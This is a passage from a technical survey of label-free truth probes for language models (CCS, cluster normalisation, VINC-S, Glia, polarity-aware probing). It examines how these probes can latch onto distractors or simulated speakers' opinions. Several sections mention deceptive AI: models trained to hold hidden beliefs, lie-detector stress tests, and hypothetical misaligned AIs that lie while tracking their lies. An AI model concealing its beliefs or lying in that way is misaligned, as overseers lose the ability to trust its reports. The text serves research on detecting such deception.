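The experiments also show that it is ambiguous what a truth probe should report. If the prompt labels a premise incorrect, a model could accept the label and judge the next statement on that basis, or it could rely on its own assessment of the premise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* defines an error score for each possibility, and no probe can score zero on both. "True given this text" and "true" are different features, but either one satisfies both losses when the two members of a contrast pair share the same context.

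When the researchers shifted a premise's activation along a probe's direction, the following statement's position along that direction also changed. This is some evidence that models use the directions these probes find in inference, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

### Using a labelled probe to locate the failure

When CCS performs at chance, the activations may still represent truth along a direction that is less salient than some distractor. Or there may be no direction that separates true from false statements, in which case a better loss function would not help any linear probe.

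A linear probe trained with labels on the same activations can distinguish these cases. If it is accurate on held-out questions and CCS is not, the activations contained the information and CCS failed to find it. If it also performs at chance, truth probably can't be decoded linearly at that layer with that prompt. The questions have to be held out because a labelled probe can memorise its training data.

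Bürger and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tested both CCS and a labelled probe on an unseen topic. The labelled probe scored about ten points higher, so a better direction existed and CCS often missed it. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, including those with random words, but they measured this on training data. The visible grouping by sentiment is better evidence that sentiment was still present in the activations. On COPA, the second eigenvector reached 70% accuracy, so a direction at least partly aligned with the right answer was available.

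The failure of CCS in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on negation may not be due to its losses, because their probes trained with labels on the same layers reached only 53% to 60% on negated science statements. The only negations in those probes' training data were 550 statements about companies. Bürger and colleagues trained probes with labels on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from several topics, and these probes worked on both kinds. Low accuracy can therefore come from the layer or the training data, and it doesn't prove that the model lacks a linear representation of truth.

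High accuracy can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes looked like truth probes because they scored 82% on affirmative statements, but they failed on statements containing "not". The test questions must include cases where truth and the suspected distractor disagree, so that the experimenter can score the probe against both, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the random words. This works only for distractors that someone has thought of. Schouten and Bloem noticed the contrast between good and bad events in COPA only when they read the examples.

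## The opinion of a described speaker

Opinions are a more realistic distractor than random words, since ordinary prompts often mention what somebody thinks. Suppose a prompt describes a speaker called Alice. A probe could track the right answer to each question, the answer the language model represents as right, or the answer Alice would give. All three satisfy the negation rule. For example, if Alice is 80% sure a film review is positive, she should be 20% sure it is negative, and the two numbers sum to one.

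In the earlier notation, y records which answer word a text contains. Let a, m and o be the correct answer, the model's answer and Alice's answer, also coded as 1 or −1. A probe that reads any of the products y·a, y·m and y·o can satisfy both losses.

A probe for the model's own view would repeat the model's mistakes, while a probe for truth would correct them. The first probe would meet the standard in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which describes an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. Each question has only two possible answers, so at least two of a, m and o must coincide, and telling these features apart takes carefully chosen questions. Questions that Alice gets wrong and the model gets right separate her opinion from the other two. Only questions that the model gets wrong can separate truth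 from the model's view.

Collin Burns and colleagues scored CCS against the correct answers. Robert Huben objected in December 2022 that this measures latent knowledge only if the model's knowledge matches the truth exactly. He worried that CCS might work on factual questions but do worse on questions that matter more for safety, such as whether an AI plans to kill people. Burns wrote that same month that the paper had not shown that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

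### An opinion stated in the prompt

To test whether CCS would track a speaker's opinion, Farquhar and colleagues added one to the film-review prompts. The modified prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The review is followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, so her opinion carries no information about the review. The prompt then ends with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" in one member of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

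With Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS runs had split into two clusters with "Banana" and "Shed", but they did not do so here. In a plot of the top three principal components, the examples fell into two main groups by Alice's opinion, with subgroups by sentiment inside each. Sentiment was therefore still present in the activations, but less prominent than Alice's opinion. Every layer of Chinchilla the researchers tried had the same problem, and the results on BoolQ and DBpedia were similar.

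The effect also depends on how many times the prompt states the opinion. Farquhar and colleagues varied this from zero to seven, using extra sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". One statement was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions and is the most like today's chatbots, needed more, and the effect was much weaker. The main comparison for that model used five statements, and even then some CCS runs did not follow Alice. This fits the idea that salience determines which feature a probe finds, because each repetition makes the opinion more prominent.

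The wording of the prompt complicates the result. Its last sentence, "I think it is positive", is a claim about the speaker's opinion, and according to the prompt, everyone copies Alice. If the speaker copies her too, the sentence is true whenever Alice said "positive", regardless of the review's sentiment. A probe that correctly classified the sentence as true or false would therefore get the same score as one that had learned Alice's opinion.

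Farquhar and colleagues also raise the possibility that the probe only detects whether the final word matches the one Alice used. The two words match exactly when the final word agrees with her opinion. The extra sentences don't help decide between these explanations, because each one repeats the word along with the opinion. One could test the explanations by having Alice say that she loved the film or walked out of it, which would express an opinion without using either answer word.

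### An answer that Alice has not yet given

A second experiment removes the matching word. The task is to choose which of two topics fits a text, and the prompt begins with three examples that Alice has already answered. In the default version, she answers all three correctly. In the modified version, she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The fourth text is the test question. One member of the pair gives Alice's answer as "Choice 1", and the other gives it as "Choice 2".

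Half of the test texts were about companies and the rest came from 13 other topics. A probe that always matched Alice's opinion would be wrong on every company text and right on all the others. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, so Farquhar and colleagues scored the two halves separately. They used only the texts on other topics to decide which side of the threshold meant "right".

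With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. CCS did well on the other topics, so these probes had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means were less affected and stayed accurate on companies. In the top three principal components, however, the texts formed four clusters, divided by the right choice and by whether Alice would give it. Farquhar and colleagues take this to suggest that PCA and k-means are also sensitive to the modified prompt. The activations did contain an alternative to the right answer, but neither method used it.

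PCA finds the correct answer as long as that answer is slightly more salient than Alice's, whereas CCS can find either one, depending on its initialization. On this dataset, CCS was therefore more likely than the simpler methods to find Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer.

The finding depends on one model. With T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies under both prompts, probably because it had learned to recognise companies. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high on all topics under both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that repeating Alice's view would have changed this, but did not try it.

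The experiment also doesn't give Alice a false belief. She avoids the usual answer because she dislikes capitalism, which implies that she knows the text is about a company. The test sentence reports what Alice says, so a probe that predicts her wrong answer is correct about what she would say. The result shows that CCS can find the answer a character is expected to give, but not that it has found a representation of what she believes.

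The same researchers also looked for a case in which CCS clearly recovered someone else's beliefs. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and the researchers could not show that CCS had found those beliefs. They became less confident in their hypothesis, though most still put the probability that it was right at 90% to 95%, and one put it at 75%. This was the most direct test of the idea, and its messy results neither support nor refute it.

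### The argument from simulated beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect later methods too, and their case rests mainly on an argument with two premises:

1. Capable language models represent the beliefs of many agents.
2. Those beliefs satisfy the same consistency properties as the model's own.

If both premises hold, no consistency property can single out the model's own beliefs. Adding more such properties to the loss would rule out distractors like "Banana", but the probe could still find the beliefs of any agent whose beliefs also have those properties.

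The first premise is plausible because a model that predicts text from the internet has to predict what very different people will write. Farquhar and colleagues mention political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people as sources of beliefs worth representing. But these beliefs may not all be present in the activations at once, and a probe can find only what the activations contain. For example, a model may represent what an astrologer thinks only when the prompt calls for it.

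The second premise is easy to accept for negation, since someone who thinks that the Earth is flat will deny that it isn't flat. It is less clear for more demanding rules. A reader of Burns's proposal suggested checking whether a feature that classifies "P" and "if P, then Q" as true also classifies "Q" as true. The reader thought that a capable model's own beliefs would probably do better than beliefs it simulates, because there would be less benefit in spending computation to remove contradictions from the simulated ones, much as people find it harder to lie consistently than to tell the truth.

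That reply works against agents with inconsistent beliefs, but the argument needs only one other agent whose beliefs are consistent. Farquhar's group describe an agent that is almost identical to the model and wrong only about the question being asked. A model might well represent such an agent, because imagining what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. No test of logical consistency would reject this agent if its other beliefs fitted its mistake. Whether models actually represent such agents is an empirical question that the experiments with Alice don't answer.

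Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be false. If someone is certain that the Moon landing was staged, and equally certain of everything this implies, their beliefs obey the laws of probability as well as a historian's do. To tell which of them is right, one has to compare their beliefs with the world, which CCS never does.

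Other evidence about belief is harder to obtain from a language model than from a person. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that if someone keeps investing in the stock market, we can infer that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. A language model's only behaviour is producing text. Everything in its prompt can influence that text, so no prompt can show what the model "really thinks" independently of context. This is true of a default prompt that mentions no speaker as well as the prompts about Alice.

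The argument does not rule out identifying truth by properties other than consistency. In a talk about the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Varma suggested studying a model's internal mechanisms in detail to look for structural differences between truth and other features. If a model stored its own beliefs differently from those it attributes to others, a method could look for that difference directly.

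### How many candidates there are

Burns had anticipated the problem of rival beliefs in December 2022, when he described how CCS might fit into a broader plan for making AI systems honest. He expected a future language model with more knowledge than any human to keep only a few truth-like features active for a given question. These might include whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true, but probably not whether Bill Gates would call it true, unless the prompt was about his opinion.

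A search like CCS could then list these features one at a time. If the model's own belief was among them, identifying it would take little extra information. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one candidate out of eight, and ten are enough to pick one out of 1,024. Burns usually imagined needing between one and three.

For this last step, he suggested using questions that no human can answer. On these, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, while the model's own belief should be confidently true or false. The informativeness loss favours confident features, so including these questions in the training data might steer CCS towards the model's belief, although adding hard questions made CCS worse in the earlier tests on models trained to make errors.

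Burns also considered a harder case, in which the second candidate is what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI lies wherever its answers differ from the model's own beliefs. If the AI has to keep track of its lies, its representations should predict those disagreements better than the model's own representations do. This difference would make it possible to tell the two candidates apart.

The proposal depends on the model representing the truth of statements that no human can check. Burns argued that it would, because a good text predictor should predict another correct answer after a prompt containing several hard questions answered correctly, and representing truth would help it do so. He put the probability of this hypothesis at about 75% to 80%, allowing for changes to the prompt or training that might be needed to make it true.

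To keep the search from finding the same feature twice, Burns suggested that each new feature might have to be uncorrelated with the ones already found. But truth and human opinion agree on most ordinary questions. If they agree on 80% of a balanced set, their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so once the search had found one, the rule would exclude the other. A looser rule could avoid this but would also let in more near-copies of features already found.

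Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there will be only a few candidates, because language models can represent many features and the beliefs of other agents would be useful to them. They also doubt that the right candidate would be easy to recognise. The simulated agents don't have to be human, so they may give confident answers to questions no human can answer, and Burns's test would not exclude them. For example, a misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a very good model of an aligned one. Some features might also appear only under particular prompts, so a list made with one prompt could leave out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they have no solid empirical evidence against Burns's hypothesis.

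Huben had made a similar objection. Burns expected about three features, one each for a human, an aligned AI and a misaligned AI. Huben thought there could be hundreds, such as one for a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and another for a superhuman liberal. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. He allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, and asked for an experiment to check.

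A commenter on Burns's proposal pointed out that a model may store facts in groups, which a probe can combine in many ways. Suppose the activations represent ten groups of facts along ten perpendicular directions. For each group, the probe's weight can be positive, which classifies those facts correctly, or negative, which reverses their labels. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probes, or 512 if we count a probe and its reverse as one. All are equally consistent, but only one classifies all ten groups correctly.

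Another commenter replied that a model cannot represent exponentially many features, because it has a limited number of parameters. This is a good objection to the claim that a model stores hundreds of complete worldviews. But it doesn't make the search much easier, because the model has to store only the ten groups, and the probe combines them itself.

Some candidates may not be anyone's opinion. Huben gave the example of a feature that records the answer word unreliably. Suppose it is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", but both signs are flipped in 5% of the pairs. Its mean is 0.9 for the "Yes" texts and −0.9 for the "No" texts. After normalisation, 95% of the pairs have values of 0.1 and −0.1, and the rest have −1.9 and 1.9. The two values in each pair are always equal and opposite, so the consistency loss is zero, and scaling up θ makes the informativeness loss arbitrarily small. The probe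 then answers "yes" to 95% of the questions. Burns told Huben that in practice the method seemed to work and did not find such strange features. Levinstein and Herrmann later trained probes that did detect "not" after normalisation, so the concern was reasonable.

### Whether a base model has beliefs of its own

These proposals assume that the model has beliefs of its own. In a discussion of the experiments with Alice, one reader denied this for Chinchilla, a base model trained only to predict text. The reader said that such a model simulates the people who might have written a text and has no opinion apart from theirs. The closest thing to its own knowledge would be the best estimate it can form from all its training text before it adapts to a particular writer. The reader suggested looking for this estimate about halfway through the model's layers.

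Another participant replied that a good text predictor needs a concept of reality that is separate from what any speaker believes. In one example, some children say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, but they don't know that their father has already eaten them. The next sentence of the story should say that there are no cookies, even though all the children expect some. A model can predict this more easily if it keeps track of what is actually in the kitchen.

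The example is convincing, but it concerns what is true in a story. A probe that found this feature would track what is true in whatever text the model was reading, which may differ from what is true in the world. The first reader accepted that a model could build such a picture of the world, but doubted that it would store real facts in a form that is easy to tell apart from common beliefs or vampire lore.

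The researchers who ran the experiments said they chose Chinchilla for practical reasons. They agreed that the lack of models trained to act as assistants was a significant limitation, but they expected to find simulated beliefs in those models too. Their paper avoids the question of whether language models believe anything. Farquhar and colleagues want to access the thing in a model's weights that causes it to make consistently successful predictions, whatever it is called.

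Several philosophers have defended the idea that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject recent arguments that they cannot, and note that systems often have to track the truth to achieve other goals. They consider it largely an empirical question whether language models do so. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the objections that models only predict the next word and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain their behaviour. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like. These arguments don't justify the inference behind CCS, because even if a model has beliefs of its own, a consistent feature in its activations could represent someone else's.

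### Role-play in current models

For models trained as assistants, one can define the model's own view as what the assistant says when it isn't playing another role. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, call a position a "default belief" if the ordinary assistant expresses it consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked consistency by sampling five responses to each question. They discarded questions that the assistant got wrong, so default belief and truth always coincide in their data. The experiment therefore tests only whether a probe can distinguish the two from a persona's belief, not from each other.

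Von Klinski and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 responses, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. The researchers also placed the assistant's correct answers after the character's instructions, so that a probe couldn't separate the two kinds of response by the instructions alone. Many of the eight linear probes they took from earlier research failed, particularly in this setting.

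Three further tests looked for the features these probes had learned instead of truth. The first introduced a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who believes 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. The anti-capitalist Alice gave answers she apparently knew were wrong, so she had no false belief for a probe to follow. The second test made the false answer more likely than the true one, and the third made the correct answer break a formatting instruction that the wrong answer obeyed. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests.

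A new linear probe passed all of them and separated true from false answers best under role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions. The result gives Burns's side some support, because it suggests that a model's default view can remain readable along a single direction while the model plays someone who disagrees. But the improvement came from choosing training data in which truth was not correlated with the competing features, and the researchers had to know which features to look for.

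Testing a probe on beliefs that the model conceals is harder, because someone first has to establish what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Only a method that judged the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

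## Changes meant to keep the probe on truth

Von Klinski and colleagues could only rule out competing features they already knew about, whereas cluster normalisation is meant to remove ones that nobody has identified. Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya and others introduced it in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* as an extra step before training, so it works with CCS, CRC-TPC or any similar method.

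### Normalising within clusters

Ordinary normalisation leaves the product of the answer word and a distractor, such as "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of the prompt. An experimenter who knew about the two words could remove it by subtracting separate means for the two groups of prompts. Cluster normalisation looks for such groups automatically:

1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by these averages.
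3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean x⁺ activation from every x⁺ and the mean x⁻ activation from every x⁻, then divide each side by its standard deviation.
4. Train the probe on the result.

The averaging keeps truth from affecting the clusters, because any feature with opposite values in the two members of a pair cancels out. For example, let y be the answer word, h the random word and a the right answer, each coded as 1 or −1, and suppose that every activation is (3h, 2y·h, y·a). The average of a pair is (3h, 0, 0), so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". In the "Banana" cluster, where h = 1, each x⁺ is (3, 2, a). If the two right answers are equally common there, the mean of the x⁺ activations is (3, 2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, a). Subtracting the mean of the x⁻ activations from each x⁻ likewise leaves (0, 0, −a), so only truth remains.

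However, the method can also remove truth. Both members of a film-review pair contain the same review, so the model may represent its sentiment in both. Suppose the activations have a fourth coordinate, 4a, for this shared sentiment. Averaging the pair keeps this coordinate, so the clusters may then separate positive reviews from negative ones. Within a cluster of positive reviews, a is always 1, so subtracting the means removes y·a as well. Laurito's group acknowledge that the method assumes the averages contain no information about knowledge, and report that this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

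Small clusters carry a similar risk. The group used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, and allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If the right answer is "yes" for four of the five pairs, subtracting the cluster's mean changes the truth coordinate of the true x⁺ texts from 1 to 0.4 and that of the false one from −1 to −1.6.

The table shows mean accuracies in per cent for film reviews with Mistral-7B. The group trained 50 probes per setting on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

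| Distractor and method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word, CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion, CRC-TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The test reviews received only ordinary normalisation, because a probe should also work on texts that don't fit the training clusters. The gains therefore come from a better probe direction, not from easier test data. Cluster normalisation usually helped on five other models, though it helped less when the distractor was an opinion. On Phi-2, it made the CCS probes worse in the opinion test.

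The test with random words is stronger evidence for cluster normalisation than the test with Alice's opinion. In the Alice test, with ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B classified sentiment at close to chance accuracy, but only a few followed her opinion. Cluster normalisation raised the probes' accuracy, but it may have done so by fixing some other problem.

Laurito's group could not test the method on the anti-capitalist Alice, whose opinion the prompt only implies. No CCS probe on Mistral-7B gave her wrong answers about companies, even with ordinary normalisation, and CRC-TPC was 100% accurate on them. The group suspect that the implied opinion is less salient in a model of this size than in Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters. Yet the prompt cut the accuracy of Mistral's output on company texts from 96% to 39%, so the model apparently imitated Alice's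 answers while its activations still separated the right choice from the wrong one. The output wasn't a false report, since the prompt asked what Alice says, but the result shows that a label-free probe can recover the right answer when the output gives someone else's answer.

Cluster normalisation did little to make CCS less sensitive to prompt wording. The group repeated the "literal" and "professor" tests on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, because they considered too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. CCS was 66% accurate with the default prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor one, and cluster normalisation changed each figure by at most one point. A probe trained with labels scored 81% under all three prompts, which weakens the defence that CCS depends on wording only because the activations contain less information under some prompts.

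### Adding paraphrases and labels

Another approach requires the feature to be consistent under paraphrase as well as negation, since someone who accepts a statement should also accept its paraphrases. EleutherAI added this requirement to VINC-S, whose name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

The method starts with several paraphrases of each x⁺ and each x⁻. For a direction w of length one, let X̄ and Ȳ be the average positions of the two sets of paraphrases along w. VINC-S picks the w that maximises

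αV + γN + σS − βI

where the four weights are zero or positive and the terms are as follows.

| Term | Definition | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| V, variance | Var(X̄) + Var(Ȳ) | Questions that lie far apart along w |
| N, negation consistency | −2 Cov(X̄, Ȳ) | Opposite positions for the two answers |
| S, supervision | The variance between the mean true and the mean false activation | A wide gap between labelled true and false texts |
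| I, paraphrase variation | The average variance among paraphrases of the same text | Different positions for texts with the same meaning |

The method reduces to CRC-TPC on the averaged activations when it uses only V and N, weighted equally. When it uses only S, it returns the line between the mean true and the mean false activation. Before solving for w, EleutherAI also erases linear information about which answer and which paraphrase template a text contains.

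The paraphrase term can penalize only distractors that depend on wording. Suppose a random word at the end of each paraphrase puts one paraphrase of a question at 3 and another at −3. Their variance is 9, so the term penalizes the direction. If all the paraphrases of that question end in the same word, the variance is zero and there is no penalty. The term doesn't penalize an opinion either, because if Alice thinks a film is good, she will agree with any rewording of that judgement. The labels can penalize her opinion, but only if she is wrong about some of the labelled questions.

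In EleutherAI's tests on the models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, no method generalised predictably better than the rest. Paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and the labels helped somewhat, but no more than the variance term. EleutherAI still consider paraphrase invariance worth revisiting in more capable models, whose beliefs may depend less on wording.

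### Making the probabilities sum to one

Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, removed the consistency loss altogether. Their method, Glia, gives each text a score N and passes the two scores in a pair through a softmax:

P(x⁺) = e^N(x⁺) / (e^N(x⁺) + e^N(x⁻))

P(x⁻) has the same denominator, so the two probabilities always sum to one. Even a probe with random weights is therefore perfectly consistent, so consistency can't help choose between probes.

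The formula also equals σ(N(x⁺) − N(x⁻)). For a linear score, P(x⁺) therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations, which also determines a CCS probe's answer. Features with the same value in both members of the pair cancel out. A probe can still learn the product of the answer word and a random word, because that product has opposite values in the two members and does not cancel.

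Glia replaces the consistency loss with an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over both answers. A second term, min{P(x⁺), P(x⁻)}^0.3, rewards decisive answers and has ten times the weight. If we compute the entropy separately for each pair, the total loss is about 7.4 for (0.5, 0.5) and 2.4 for both (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies here too, because swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss.

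Glia may even pick up more distractors than CCS does, because its probes are small neural networks with two hidden layers. These networks can compute the product of two features themselves, while a linear probe can find the product only if the language model has already computed it.

Glia still did very well on ordinary tasks. Scoville and colleagues tested it on film and product reviews, contract clauses and legal questions from online posts. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. With Mistral-7B, Glia averaged 92.3, compared with 69.7 for CCS and 96.1 for a probe trained on half of the labelled test data. The prompts for the legal tasks included six solved examples, which gave the language model some labels.

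Little of this improvement came from the new loss when the language model was Mistral. The table gives F1 scores on the contract clauses after removing one component at a time.

| Version | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full Glia | 93.4 | 80.1 |
| With the CCS loss instead | 92.1 | 69.6 |
| Without descriptive labels | 86.5 | 75.7 |
| With one probe instead of the most confident of nine | 93.1 | 70.4 |
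| Original CCS | 69.0 | 51.2 |

On Mistral, restoring the CCS loss lowered the score by 1.3 points, while removing the descriptive labels lowered it by 6.9. These labels replace "Yes" and "No" with phrases such as "Cap on liability" and "No cap on liability". They probably help by making the intended contrast more salient, which would fit the earlier evidence that the pairs matter more than the losses. The loss made a larger difference on Llama, at 10.5 points. None of the four datasets contains a planted distractor, so Glia's high scores don't show that it would resist one.

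### Deciding which side is true

Glia also includes a way to decide which side of the threshold means "yes". Before the label-free training, Scoville and colleagues briefly train the probe on the activations of the bare answer phrases, with a target of 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so that it starts out biased toward one orientation. With Mistral-7B, the average score was 92.2 with this procedure and 92.3 when they used the test labels to choose the orientation. With Llama-3-8B, the scores were 74.2 and 84.5. Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure sometimes leaves a probe with "yes" and "no" reversed.

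Burns and colleagues proposed a method that relies on the logic of conjunctions instead, and Bashkansky and colleagues used it. When a probe puts two statements in different groups, the group that receives their conjunction is the false one. Taking a majority vote over many pairs allows for some mistakes by the model.

The test works because a conjunction is true only if both parts are true, but false if either part is false. A probe with every answer reversed, including those for conjunctions, would accept a conjunction whenever it accepted at least one part, as if "and" meant "or". The test can detect the reversal from this error.

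But the test does not show that the probe has found truth. Someone might believe that Napoleon was born in Peru and that cats are not mammals. This person would reject the joint statement "Cats are mammals and Napoleon was born in Peru". A probe for their beliefs would group it with "Cats are mammals", and the test would label that group false. The test would correctly identify what the person rejects, but the probe would be wrong about both cats and Napoleon.

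The same holds for any number of statements. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to n simple statements, and each assignment determines the truth value of every conjunction by the usual rule. Conjunctions rule out a probe that reverses every truth value, but they don't distinguish between these 2ⁿ assignments.

Joint questions can still expose cruder distractors. A probe that detects whether a question begins with W would classify each joint question by its first part. If the order of the parts were random, the joint questions would split about evenly between the two groups, and neither group would look like the false one. An even split therefore suggests that the feature doesn't combine as beliefs do. A lopsided split is compatible with truth, but also with popular opinion or Alice's opinion.

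### Comparing a statement with its opposite

A probe could also satisfy the losses on each question and still accept both a statement and its opposite. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, introduced polarity-aware CCS to check for this. They present it as a way to evaluate probes and models, and don't claim it makes the probe more accurate.

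The data consist of pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", so an ordinary CCS probe gives four probabilities per pair. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the probabilities for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ those for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should mean rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺.

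Polar consistency measures the departure from this pattern:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The signs make it negative when the probe prefers the safe statement under one answer word and the harmful statement under the other. Despite the name, the ideal value is zero. The contradiction index is

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

and it is high when the probe gives both statements the same verdict. Sadiekh and colleagues supply the first three examples in the table, and the last row is a probe that always outputs 0.5.

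| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Accepting the harmful statement scores almost as well as accepting the safe one, so the metrics are not enough to tell which one a probe accepts. The indifferent probe has a perfect PC, and only its CI shows a problem. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a single metric and add a third, which measures how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements.

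They tested 16 models and divided them at two billion parameters. On the two main datasets, accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the larger models' layers but in only 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. Models with instruction tuning or training on hate speech and safety tended to be more accurate and to have lower values on both metrics. Among the larger models, where accuracy was at least 75%, the median PC was 0.055 and the median CI was 0.410. That CI is close to the 0.50 of an indifferent probe. A perfectly symmetrical probe would have the same CI if its probabilities were only about 0.71 and 0.29.

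As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that "Single mothers are not responsible parents" became "Single mothers are ttt responsible parents". If the probe relied on other words in the sentence, the replacement should make little difference. In the larger models, it changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, whereas switching between the two main datasets changed them by 0.030 and 0.073. Five other replacements, including "moo" and "432", also lowered accuracy wherever the original accuracy was at least 62.5%.

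The control is good evidence that the probes respond to the meaning of "not", but it can't show that they respond to truth, because removing "not" from the sentence about single mothers changes both whether it is true and whether it is insulting. The labels in these datasets record harmfulness, and the safe statement is generally also the one a well-informed person would accept. A probe for truth, for harmlessness or for what a polite assistant would endorse could therefore get the same scores on all three metrics.

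Separating these features would require statements on which they differ, such as the flattering falsehood "Nurses never make mistakes" or the unflattering truth "Some nurses steal from patients". A probe's improvement after instruction and safety training also doesn't show which feature it found. This training teaches models to treat harmful content differently, which should make harmfulness more salient, so a probe for harmfulness would improve too.

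### Looking for more than one feature

The eigenvalues from Schouten and Bloem can indicate that a dataset contains several contrast-consistent features, without requiring labels or a guess about the distractor. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the method yields either an accurate probe or an explanation of why one is hard to find.

But a strong distractor can also produce one large eigenvalue. In the earlier example, with values of ±1 for truth and ±3 for the distractor, the distractor's eigenvalue is nine times that of truth. The dataset therefore appears to isolate one feature, but the top direction doesn't help find true answers.

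Correlated features are even harder to tell apart. Suppose truth and a distractor vary equally, lie along perpendicular directions and agree on 80% of a balanced set of questions. Both eigenvalues would be 2 if the features were uncorrelated, but with this correlation they are 3.2 and 0.8, so the first again stands out. Its direction is an equal mixture of truth and the distractor. A probe along that direction scores zero on every question where the two features disagree, and those are the questions that could show which feature the probe had found.

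The eigenvalues are therefore better for detecting a possible problem than for ruling one out, because their size doesn't show what a direction represents. Whether one or several are large, it makes sense to read the most extreme examples along each corresponding direction, as Schouten and Bloem did to discover the good and bad events in COPA.

### Sanity checks for new methods

Farquhar and colleagues offer their experiments as sanity checks for later methods that try to find a model's knowledge. The checks involve adding an irrelevant word to the prompts, stating or implying a character's opinion, and changing the instructions, then scoring the probe against both the right answer and the planted feature. The paper's first theorem also suggests a check that needs no language model: whether an arbitrary yes-or-no feature can satisfy a new loss perfectly. If it can, a low loss isn't evidence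 that the probe has found truth. Glia's decisiveness term and negation consistency in VINC-S both fail this check.

Baselines are just as important, because a repaired probe's accuracy may come from the contrast pairs. The random probes in Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* are one suitable baseline. Bashkansky and colleagues added "early exit" baselines, which decode an answer from an intermediate layer the way the model decodes its final layer. A probe that does no better than this has found nothing that the model couldn't already express at that layer.

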